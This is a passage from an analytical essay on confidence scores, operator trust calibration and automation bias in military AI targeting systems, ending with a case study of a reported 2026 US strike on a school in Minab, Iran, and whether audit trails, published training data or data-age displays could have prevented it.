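Critics can object that confidence scores work only where they are least needed. In a new war the base rate is unknown, the vehicles look different and the enemy is trying to deceive the detector. Any percentage on the screen is then a guess, and a well-designed display makes it look more credible. The evidence supports much of this objection. Temperature scaling made EVA's scores worse on badly damaged images. Existing methods can estimate calibration in a new setting from unlabelled images alone, but Penso finds that they often fail when that setting is very different from the old one.

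Software does not have to show a percentage. In *Military AI*, independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that a score should always come with the range of situations in which testers validated the system, and should show whether the present case falls inside it. Outside that range, the system's authority to act should shrink automatically and pass to a human. Oktenli adds that a buyer can write this into a contract and audit it, which is harder to do with an instruction to trust machines appropriately.

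For the launcher detector, the validated range might be vehicles on sand or steppe, in daylight, from two named sensors at angles between 15° and 60°. If the detector marked a vehicle in snow, the screen would show "possible launcher, untested in snow" with no confidence score. The software would also keep the detection out of target nominations until an analyst had identified the vehicle from another source. This meets the objection for any condition on the list, but not for conditions that nobody thought to list, such as a new kind of netting. A check for unfamiliar images will catch only some of those.

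A strict range could also leave a force without usable scores in the opening days of a war, when, as Manson points out, algorithms suited to the terrain and the enemy's weapons matter most. Pierson finds limited doctrine on handling confidence scores and uncertainty in operations, so units might have to improvise. The force could at first use the detector only to direct drones and analysts, and have them record what each vehicle turned out to be. If they check a random 300 of the detector's alarms in snow and 200 are launchers, the force can report that such alarms are right about 67% of the time, give or take five percentage points. The figure would hold until the snow melted, the enemy changed its methods or the share of launchers on the roads changed.

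## How operators use confidence information

A confidence score such as 67% is useful only if operators who see it make better decisions than operators who don't. It might help, because operators rarely have time to check every detection, and good scores show which ones are most likely to be wrong.

Suppose the launcher detector marks 100 vehicles, 20 of them wrongly, and an analyst has time to check 30 against another source. If the analyst knows only that the detector is right 80% of the time, they have no reason to check one vehicle before another, and 30 random checks will find six errors on average, leaving 14. If the screen also shows a confidence score for each vehicle, and 15 of the errors are among the 30 lowest scores, checking those 30 will find 15 errors and leave five.

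In practice, an analyst might ignore the confidence scores, or accept every high one without looking at the picture. Psychologists call the process of matching a person's trust in a system to its reliability "trust calibration". This is separate from the calibration of the scores themselves, since an operator can trust a well-calibrated detector far too much.

### Pilots and combat identification aids

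The best evidence that confidence information helps operators comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots an automated aid for handling icing. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving cockpit simulator. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw a continuously updated display of its confidence. The pilots with the display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Reversing matters because wing and tail icing require nearly opposite recoveries, and continuing with the wrong one makes the stall worse.

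The groups were small, but the participants were professionals doing a realistic version of their own job. They also got quick feedback, which analysts often lack. A pilot finds out within seconds whether the aircraft is recovering, whereas an analyst who accepts a lorry as a launcher may never learn of the mistake.

*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) examines an aid meant to prevent friendly fire. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the aid shows "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Twenty-four people used a simulated version at different levels of reliability, and the researchers told half of them the level. Those who were told were better at adjusting how readily they treated an "unknown"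 as hostile. But how much participants relied on the aid correlated with their trust in it and not with their beliefs about its reliability, so knowing a reliability figure is evidently not enough to make people act on it.

The form of the display also affected how people used the aid. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, showed an aid's reliability either as a pie chart or as a random mesh, a patch of colours mixed in matching proportions, and placed it either with the target's identity or apart from it. Participants in a simulated combat task relied on the aid more appropriately when reliability and identity were shown together, and they told targets apart better with the mesh than with the pie. When participants saw only brief still scenes, the mesh had an advantage only at lower levels of reliability.

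Fewer experiments use real weapons. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers wore goggles that reduced their vision and fired rifles fitted with an aid that was right either 100% or 60% of the time. Both visibility and the aid's reliability had significant effects, but the experiment did not test whether a confidence display would have helped.

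Results from simulations with civilians need particular caution when applied to military operators. *Leading the Convoy* reports that military participants experienced the same simulated situation differently from civilians and made different decisions.

### Newer displays for target recognition

Two recent military tests gave different results, partly because they measured different things. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) describes a simulated battle on a tactical map, where software had identified the targets with varying certainty. One version of the map showed the probabilities in a label beside each target. The other showed a dot that revealed them only when users moved the pointer over it. Users were more aware of the situation with the labels, probably because they could not miss the probabilities. The sample was small, and the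 simulation paused at decision points, so the test reveals little about operators under time pressure.

In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested how serving soldiers make quick decisions. They recruited 36 soldiers and analysed data from 29. In virtual reality, a figure in camouflage walked towards each soldier from 50 or 75 metres away. The soldier had to decide whether it was a friend or an enemy while watching nearby windows for a civilian. Responses took 3.3 seconds on average. In some trials, the soldier saw only a box around the figure. In others, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy.

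Gardony and colleagues expected the estimates to improve accuracy and the dots to work best, but they found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. At long range, the displays may have done harm. When the camouflage was unmixed and the soldiers had only the box, 18% of their "enemy" calls were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" calls. The researchers attribute this caution about calling someone an enemy to military training. The error rate for "enemy" calls was 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar, while the rate for "friendly" calls hardly changed.

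The simulated estimates became more accurate as the figure came closer. The soldiers therefore seem to have relied on the display most when it was least accurate, because they could also see least for themselves then. This result is tentative because the 95% intervals for wrong "enemy" calls overlap, running from 6% to 34% with the box and from 20% to 47% with the dots, and the interval printed for the bar does not contain the bar's estimated rate.

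People other than soldiers can also be cautious when they classify threats without an aid. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) had 35 people, mostly students, classify simulated ships as friendly, uncertain or suspect. When participants made mistakes, they tended to choose the less threatening class. In their next experiment, the researchers plan to add software that estimates its own reliability, which could show whether such an aid also weakens this caution.

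The accuracy of the confidence information matters as well as its form. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) asked 16 engineers and scientists at one company to work with two image classifiers. Both correctly labelled 80% of everyday pictures of animals and vehicles. One signalled for help based on its ordinary softmax score, and the other based on a second network trained to predict whether the label was correct. Participants had five seconds to decide whether to take over.

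The first round had eight participants, and the classifier made about ten errors in each session of 50 images. On average, participants let 4.75 of these errors through with the softmax score and 2.37 with the better self-assessment. Needless takeovers fell from 9.37 to 4.1. Final accuracy rose from 90% to 95%, although the classifier was no better. A second round with another eight people gave similar results. All the participants had experience with AI, and the researchers have a patent pending on the method, so an independent test with military images would be worthwhile.

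Better-calibrated trust doesn't always improve decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust in a model that predicted incomes, but did not make the joint decisions of person and model more accurate. To improve on the model's decisions, people also need some knowledge that the model lacks. An analyst who sees a confidence score of 0.55 but has only the blurred picture the model used can't do much to correct its answer.

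### What operators already believe about AI

Operators' experience with AI may affect their attitudes to its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national-security identification task, with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding.

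The participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake. A follow-up in May 2025 compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias among military personnel. He added that the cadets' training probably isn't representative of the US military. Cadets also differ from the public in age, education and selection, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

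*Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a US Army Research Laboratory position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues, reports that people's trust tends to lag behind changes in a system's reliability. People also react more strongly to a system's failures than to its successes. An operator who has used the launcher detector on sand for months may therefore keep trusting it for a while after the first snow, then lose all trust in it after one embarrassing mistake.

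### Number, word, range, warning or date

Suppose tests show that the detector's alarms in snow are right 67% of the time, give or take five points. The screen could show this as "67%", seven dots out of ten, the word "likely" or the range "62% to 72%". It could also include a warning that an image is unlike the training data, or the age of the database entry behind a nomination.

Gardony and colleagues cite earlier research in which people, especially people less comfortable with numbers, understood frequencies, such as seven out of ten, better than percentages. Their own experiment shows that a display based on this research can still fail to improve quick decisions.

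Words are faster to read than percentages but vaguer. In his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, the former CIA officer Richards Heuer describes an experiment in which 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to phrases from intelligence reports. They largely agreed on "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the others. A force can define "likely" as 60% to 80%, but then it has to train people to remember the definition or print it beside the word.

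In an experiment on general-knowledge questions, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Readers judged accuracy better after the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence.

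A range is the only one of these forms that shows how much testing supports a figure. But Gardony and colleagues note that even experts often misread error bars, the usual way to draw a range. An operator with ten seconds to decide would probably take the same action at 62% as at 72%, so the range adds little. A range is much more useful to a planner when its two ends would lead to different actions. For example, if an alarm has between a 4% and a 31% chance of being real, a planner with few drones might send one at 31% but not at 4%.

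A warning of unfamiliar input means that the usual confidence figure may not apply. Tomsett and colleagues argue that an explanation of the software's output can complement such a warning. Elsewhere in their invented example, an analyst sees that the software classified a vehicle mainly by its camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy uses this pattern on several types of vehicle and so doubts the label. Such an explanation takes longer to interpret than a warning and is useful only to someone who knows about the camouflage.

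The age of data may be easier to act on than a measure of confidence. An analyst who reads "last observed seven years ago" knows to ask for a new image. Showing the elapsed time saves the analyst from subtracting dates and makes an old record harder to overlook.

| Form | Advantage | What is known under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Supports comparisons and calculations | Little. A printed label did better than a hidden one on the tactical map, but the simulation paused for decisions |
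| Dots or bar | Quick to see | No clear gain in decisions of about three seconds, and possibly more wrong "enemy" calls at long range (Gardony and colleagues) |
| Category in words | Quick to read | The NATO officers disagreed about meanings without any need for time pressure |
| Range | Shows how uncertain the estimate is | None of the experiments described here tested one |
| Warning or request for help | Directs attention to doubtful cases | Fewer missed errors with a five-second limit, but on everyday images (Warmsley and colleagues) |
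| Age of data | Suggests a specific check | None of the experiments described here tested one |

Displays also differ in whether they describe a situation or recommend an action. In an earlier simulator experiment on icing, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared a display that showed pilots where the ice was with one that recommended what to do. Both helped when their information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than they did with no aid, especially with the display that gave commands. This suggests that "vehicle resembling a launcher, 67%" is a safer message than "nominate", because the operator still has to consider what the evidence supports.

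### Overload, false precision, permission and blame

Critics of confidence displays worry that numbers overload people who are already watching maps, video and messages. This is a good reason to show fewer numbers. Software could display a cue only when it would change what the operator should do, for instance when a second image is needed. Okamura and Yamada (2020) found that performance improved with cues that appeared only when people trusted a system too much or too little. But operators may take the absence of a warning as approval, so the screen needs to distinguish "checked, no warning" from "not checked".

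Confidence scores can also look more precise than they are. If the developers estimated calibration from 300 detections, the margin of error is several percentage points, so the difference between 0.86 and 0.87 is meaningless. Rounding to the nearest tenth removes most of this false precision, but it also exaggerates some small differences. For example, 0.84 becomes 0.8 and 0.85 becomes 0.9, so the log still needs to include the exact score.

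A more serious danger is that operators treat a high score as permission to strike. Seeing "90%" on a display may lead a tired analyst to stop checking, or a commander short of targets to lower the threshold. But hiding the score would leave in place the threshold that determines which vehicles are displayed, and operators could no longer see how narrowly a vehicle passed it. Under a better rule, a low score or a warning could require more checks, but no score, however high, would remove the need for a second source.

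Changing the order in which operators see information may also help. Marusich and colleagues describe "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they can accept a machine's answer. The software might ask the analyst to label the vehicle before it shows the detector's label, or it might simply delay showing that label. Kunar and colleagues found that people doing computer-aided searches missed fewer objects when the computer's marks appeared only after they had searched for themselves. At least one study found that cognitive forcing mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. These methods also take time, so a force could reserve them for nominations where a mistake would be hardest to reverse.

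Finally, a confidence figure can expose the operator to blame. After a bad strike, officials can say the operator saw "67%" on the screen and knew the risk. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. Removing the figure would be a poor remedy, because the operator would have less information and might well be blamed anyway. Logs of the review offer some protection if they also show whether another source was available.

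Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer automation-bias errors when the experimenters held them accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. But the students could check other instruments. Holding an analyst to the same standard would be unreasonable if they had only 20 seconds per nomination and no second source, and responsibility should then lie mainly with whoever set the pace.

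### Learning a system as a handler learns a dog

Some philosophers think that those who try to explain opaque systems and attach numbers to them misunderstand how people come to trust things they can't see inside. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that familiarity matters more than transparency, and that soldiers should get to know such systems the way handlers get to know military dogs. A handler can't see into a dog's mind and may know less about animal psychology than a scientist does, but can still sense when the dog is likely to misbehave because they have trained and worked together.

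Under the proposal, handlers would work with a system throughout its life. They would be present while developers train the model, see its mistakes and the data behind them, and try to trick or "break" it. During operations, they would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use it, and could halt a strike if they thought the risk to civilians was too high. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have some say in retraining. Wood makes the handler responsible for what the system does, as a dog handler is for a dog let off the leash.

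In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) defend trained intuition more generally. They argue that a person can notice morally important features of a situation that no rulebook lists. For example, a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy combatant but miss a reason not to attack. They also treat judgement as a finite resource, which is a reason not to make one analyst review hundreds of nominations in a shift, and to want scores that show which nominations deserve the most thought.

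An operator who had spent a week trying to fool the launcher detector might discover that long loads on flatbed lorries confuse it, and so quickly recognise a timber lorry that it had mistaken for a launcher. The operator could not have learned this from a summary figure such as "67% in snow".

But experience is a poor guide to rare errors. If a detector mislabels 1% of lorries, 37% of operators who each watch it classify 100 lorries will see no mistakes. Even a large difference in reliability can be hard to notice. An aid that is right 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine of its first ten cases right, which would make it look like one that is right 90% of the time.

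Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) incidentally tested something close to this in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*. They gave 22 drone operators a simulated target-identification aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time, and the operators had to verify each alert. The researchers intended the two versions to produce clearly different levels of trust, but they did not. Their analysis suggests that fatigue affected the result, with the most tired operators distinguishing most sharply between the two aids. The study was small, and brief compared with a handler's training, so it is stronger evidence against quick familiarisation than against Wood's full programme.

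Psychologists distinguish between learning a rate from a description and learning it from experience. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) applied the distinction to warnings about fraudulent websites. In experiments with simple gambles, people who learn the odds from experience tend to give rare outcomes too little weight. A handler who has seen a thousand correct detections may likewise give too little weight to the chance that the next one is wrong, and a measured error rate would help correct this.

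Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it should be trusted only where the environment is regular enough to learn and people get adequate feedback. A dog handler usually sees what the dog does, but an analyst often gets no such feedback, and the enemy keeps changing how its vehicles look.

The analogy with a dog is weakest when the model changes, because developers may replace a detector every few weeks with a version that may have different faults. Wood acknowledges other differences. For example, one fault in a networked system can spread across many weapons at once. Soldiers may also grow too attached to machines. One ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a bomb-disposal robot. Tomsett and colleagues add that members of a hastily formed coalition may have to use each other's software with no time to get to know it.

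Familiarity and measurement are compatible. Wood accepts that explanations and technical knowledge can help a handler who already knows the system, and that nobody can be sure how the system will behave in a new environment. The handler approach is most practical for a small team that keeps one drone system for months. It would be hard to apply to a platform with 100,000 users, most of whom will never meet its developers.

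### Whether the whole team fits its task

In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that armed forces pay too much attention to the reliability of models and too little to the combination of people, software, data and procedures. He calls the quality that matters "cognitive fit", meaning how well this combination helps a unit understand and adapt to its surroundings.

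Pfaff accepts reliability as a good standard for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because someone can in principle check the answer and retrain the model. His concern, which is narrower than the title suggests, is with software that proposes plans or predicts what an enemy will do. A plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed despite bad reasoning, so an error rate can't show whether it was sound. A confidence score for "the enemy will withdraw tonight" therefore means much less than one for the label "launcher".

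He would instead ask these questions repeatedly during operations. Does the system present relevant information accurately and clearly? Do the people and software together produce plausible explanations that fit the context? Does feedback lead them to revise their understanding of the situation when it is wrong? On this view, uncertainty is a useful signal that the unit should look again.

It is also useful to assess detectors together with their operators. Pfaff cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Suppose one detector makes ten errors in every 100 detections, and its wary operators catch 80% of them, leaving two. A better detector makes only three errors in every 100, but its operators trust it and catch only 10% of them, leaving 2.7. A force that compared only the detectors would choose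 the team that makes more mistakes.

The numbers are invented, but a force can measure real ones by planting known errors in routine work and counting how many the operators catch. If a team catches 45 of 60 planted errors, its catch rate is about 75%, give or take 11 percentage points. The software has to remove the planted errors before any nomination reaches a commander. Without a measurement like this, "fit" is too vague for an auditor to use, since a unit can always claim to be adapting well.

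Pfaff also remarks that predators don't have to catch all the prey they chase, just enough to survive. That standard is reasonable for a staff that revises its plans every hour and can recover from a bad guess, but not for deciding whether to bomb a building, where a mistake may kill people who had no part in the decision.

### Training in a system's limits

Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short general course on AI might do more harm than good, because people who distrust algorithms could learn just enough to trust them too much. Training therefore needs to cover the particular system and the ways it fails.

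*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on accidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. It recommends combining training with changes to design and organisational processes. This is sensible because an operator who has learned to doubt a detector in snow still needs a screen that shows when the image contains snow and a procedure that allows time for a second look.

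For the launcher detector, a course could include:

- **Tested conditions.** Operators learn which sensors, angles, terrains and seasons the tests covered, the error rate in each, and which conditions nobody has tested.
- **Real mistakes.** They classify images that fooled the detector, mixed with images it got right, and find out the correct answer each time.
- **Attempts to fool it.** They try nets, decoys and unusual loads, as Wood recommends, and record what works.
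- **Changes of theatre.** They work through the same alarms at several base rates.
- **Their own judgement.** They write down a label and a confidence figure before seeing the detector's, and later learn how often each was right.
- **Refusal.** They practise rejecting a recommendation while someone playing the commander presses for an answer, and reporting a suspected fault.

Some experimental evidence supports showing operators a system's mistakes during training. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced the adviser's failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. Training should also tell operators how common each failure is. If half of the practice images contain errors, operators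 may expect half of all detections to be wrong and start rejecting correct ones.

The timing of the exercises matters because people forget and models change. Some should come at the end of a long shift, since Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that fatigue alters how operators respond to an aid. Commanders need a shorter version that teaches them what the figures in a nomination do and do not cover.

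For a platform with 100,000 users, retraining everyone with a two-hour course would take 200,000 working hours per model update. A force could instead send most users a one-page note on what has changed and require only those who nominate or approve targets to take a new practical test. If the developers can't say what has changed, even those users would have to treat the old error rates as out of date until someone has tested the new version.

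## The 2026 Minab school strike and the three requirements

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US records reportedly still listed the school as a military site. The three requirements are mostly about models, so the strike is a test of how much they can help when the fault is in a database entry.

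### What is established

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall between the school and the base to 2015, and the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Amnesty International dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes a 2018 image showing painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Air Force Times, citing a Reuters investigation, notes that the school also had its own website. The naval installation was less than 100 yards away.

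The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. Munitions experts who reviewed a video for the Washington Post identified a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence of a strike on the school site. President Trump at first suggested that Iran might be responsible. The US government has not formally accepted blame but has said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an IRGC base, according to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties.

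Counts of the dead differ:

- Iranian state media gave a figure of at least 175 in March, according to the Washington Post. A CNN report carried by KEYT attributes a different count to state media, of 168 children and 14 adults.
- Livingstone gives at least 168 dead in total, citing UN and Iranian officials.
- Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156 in early April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child.
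- A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- Airwars counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded in an assessment updated on 8 October.

The prosecutor, the UN mission and Airwars nearly agree. One account gives 168 as the total and another gives it as the number of children, so somebody may have confused the two.

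### What officials told Bloomberg about the inquiry

Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former US officials on condition of anonymity. Some of them described an internal Pentagon inquiry. Many outlets have since retold Bloomberg's account, but their agreement does not confirm it independently. The officials described this sequence:

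1. The US military classified the compound as an IRGC facility, and the classification stayed in its main target database after the school opened.
2. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool with no link to that database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry.
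3. In February 2026 negotiations with Iran collapsed. Planners then had days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.
4. The site went into the Maven Smart System with its old classification and came out among the targets recommended for the first day.
5. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target, and confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout. No civilian-harm specialist looked at it. That review was optional, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who did it.

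Officials also said that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract provides.

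Palantir has since reportedly changed Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The change suggests that such a check was technically feasible before the war, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

NDTV cites a June report in the New York Times that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This fits awkwardly with the other details, because images that old would date from about 2019, after the play markings had become visible in commercial pictures. The officials' images may have been less clear, or they may have shown the building but nobody recognised it as a school.

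### What is disputed

Accounts differ on what the planners thought they were attacking. One person told the Washington Post in March that the target list identified the building as a factory. Another said an arms depot in the same area was a target but did not know whether the missile had gone to the wrong place or the intelligence was wrong. Bloomberg's sources later described an IRGC facility.

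It is also unclear how much Maven contributed to the choice of target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets. But the United States had compiled targets in Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Washington Post he would be surprised if this one had not already been on a list. Maven may therefore have raised the priority of an existing target rather than identified a new one. None of these accounts establishes that software chose the school on its own.

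In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) draws on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign to blame the analysts who compiled the list. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since comparing old and new images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, also sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

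Albergotti is probably right about where the error began. His claim about AI is weaker, because software that could have searched for the school could not have helped unless someone had set it to run that search. He also wrote in March, before Bloomberg reported that staff had expected Maven to make such checks. If that report is accurate, people mistakenly relied on a check that the software did not perform, so both the people and the software were part of the problem.

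Some residents dispute that the school was separate from the base. The Insider quotes anonymous posts claiming that it was inside the compound or belonged to the IRGC. Such posts are weak evidence. Experts also told the Washington Post that being next to or inside the compound did not make the school a lawful target.

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to NDTV, it concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". News outlets report different crimes. EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack", while Hindustan Times quotes a finding of "indiscriminate attacks" from the same UN report, which also covers a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The difference matters because planners who believed the school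 was a base did not intend to hit a civilian object, and a prosecutor would have to argue that recklessness was enough.

The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The United States has denied the claims, according to Outlook India. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

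### Whether the Pentagon has published the inquiry

The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026. They reached Central Command in April, according to the CNN report carried by KEYT. An official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had been almost complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the midterms (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way.

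The elections took place on 3 November. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item drawing on The Atlantic, still said the causes of the strike had not been disclosed. As of 4 December, news outlets had reported no release.

A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The requirement would have little effect while the Pentagon describes the inquiry as unfinished, and it would not by itself make the report public.

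### Would an audit trail have prevented the strike?

A complete log would settle most of the disputed facts, though merely recording a mistake would not prevent it. An investigator could see whether the entry listed the building as a factory, a depot or a base, who last changed it, and whether Maven ranked the site before or after a person nominated it. The log would also show whether anyone requested target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Central Command did.

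The US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 illustrates the limit, because the military's recording of the video feed helped to explain the deaths of ten civilians but did not prevent them. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that investigators who reviewed the recording found evidence of a child at the scene two minutes before the launch. The operators had missed the child, and the investigator, Lieutenant General Sami Said, stressed that the image was not completely obvious even on review.

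Traceable data could have been more useful at Minab if software had checked it before the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency's database assigns each potential target an identifying number and an agency responsible for updating its record. If the 2019 observation had been labeled with the target's number, a simple program could have found it and blocked the nomination until someone resolved the discrepancy.

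An audit of Maven before the war might also have helped. An auditor who knew nothing about Minab could have taken 50 sites whose use had changed, loaded their outdated entries into a test copy of the system and counted the warnings. If none had appeared, Central Command would have learned that its staff were relying on a check that did not exist.

Audits help only if someone acts on the findings. The central target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. According to The Decoder, GAO flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and the automated replacement is years behind schedule.

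### Would published training data have mattered?

On the reported facts, publishing Maven's training data would have made no difference, because the outdated classification was operational data, not training data. Outsiders could have inspected every image used to train Maven's detectors without learning that an entry for one building in Minab was wrong.

Nobody has reported that an image model examined the school and failed to recognise it. If that happened, the training data would be relevant, and an auditor might ask whether it included examples of schools on former military land. Albergotti describes software that can compare satellite images for changes, but says it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

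Publishing the operational data would have exposed the error, since anyone in Minab could have corrected it, but it would also have told Iran what the United States planned to bomb. The military could instead have compared its target list with public information without revealing the list. The Decoder mentions an automatic check against services such as Google Maps that would send discrepancies to a person. An enemy could abuse this check by registering a fake school beside a missile depot, so a discrepancy should trigger a closer look rather than automatically remove the target.

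### Would a confidence score or a date have helped?

A calibrated detector would not have corrected the record, because it could have labelled the building correctly without showing who used it, as with the vehicle at Barisha. Bloomberg's sources said confidence was high at every stage, but they seem to have meant people's belief in the classification, not a model's confidence score.

Repeated review can raise such confidence without adding evidence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 entries on a target list are wrong, and five reviewers, each using a different independent source, have a 50% chance of catching each wrong entry. On average, one or two errors would survive all five reviews. If all five reviewers consult the same database, they may well catch none, and all 50 wrong targets would go forward with five approvals.

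A force could calculate a calibrated score for the records themselves by checking a random sample of entries against new images and measuring how often entries of each age were still right. If only 80% of entries last observed seven years ago were right, the screen could show 0.80 for such a site. That score would be too low for a strike if hitting civilians is more than four times as bad as sparing a real base. Nobody has reported that the Pentagon had made such measurements.

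Showing the age of the data would probably have helped more, and sooner, because it requires no study and would have prompted analysts to ask for a new image. It is not known whether the screens at Central Command already showed the date. If they did, the fault lay in how people responded to it.

A "last reviewed" date could also have misled them by looking recent, because staff had reportedly reviewed the building several times. Warnings about the age of data also become routine when most entries are old. In Syria in the mid-2010s, US target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

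Central Command could have refused to approve any fixed target until an analyst had compared a recent image of it with an older one. Such a rule would be harder to overlook than a warning. At 20 minutes each, checking 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or less than one ten-hour shift for 40 analysts. The checks could take much longer if clouds hid some sites or analysts needed other sources. But Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from rushing to respond to an attack, especially when a country launches the operation by choice.

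### How far one case can support a rule

If the reported account is accurate, the Minab strike shows that several layers of human review are not always enough to catch an error in a shared record. It also shows that all three requirements could apply to a targeting model without covering the data that caused the deaths.

The Minab strike cannot show how common such errors are. If someone had checked 1,000 targets and found only this mistake, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 0.003% to 0.56%. At the upper end, 13,000 targets would include about 72 such errors, and at the lower end probably none. Nobody outside the military knows whether anyone made that check, and a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse would have attracted much less attention.

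Other strikes went wrong for different reasons. In the Kabul strike, the video was live, so displaying its age would not have warned anyone. Investigators mostly blamed confirmation bias and a rushed timeline of several hours, according to *DoD Says Botched Afghanistan Airstrike in Final Days of War Was Due* (2021). A force that based its rules only on Minab would fix its database but might do nothing about operators who misread current images.

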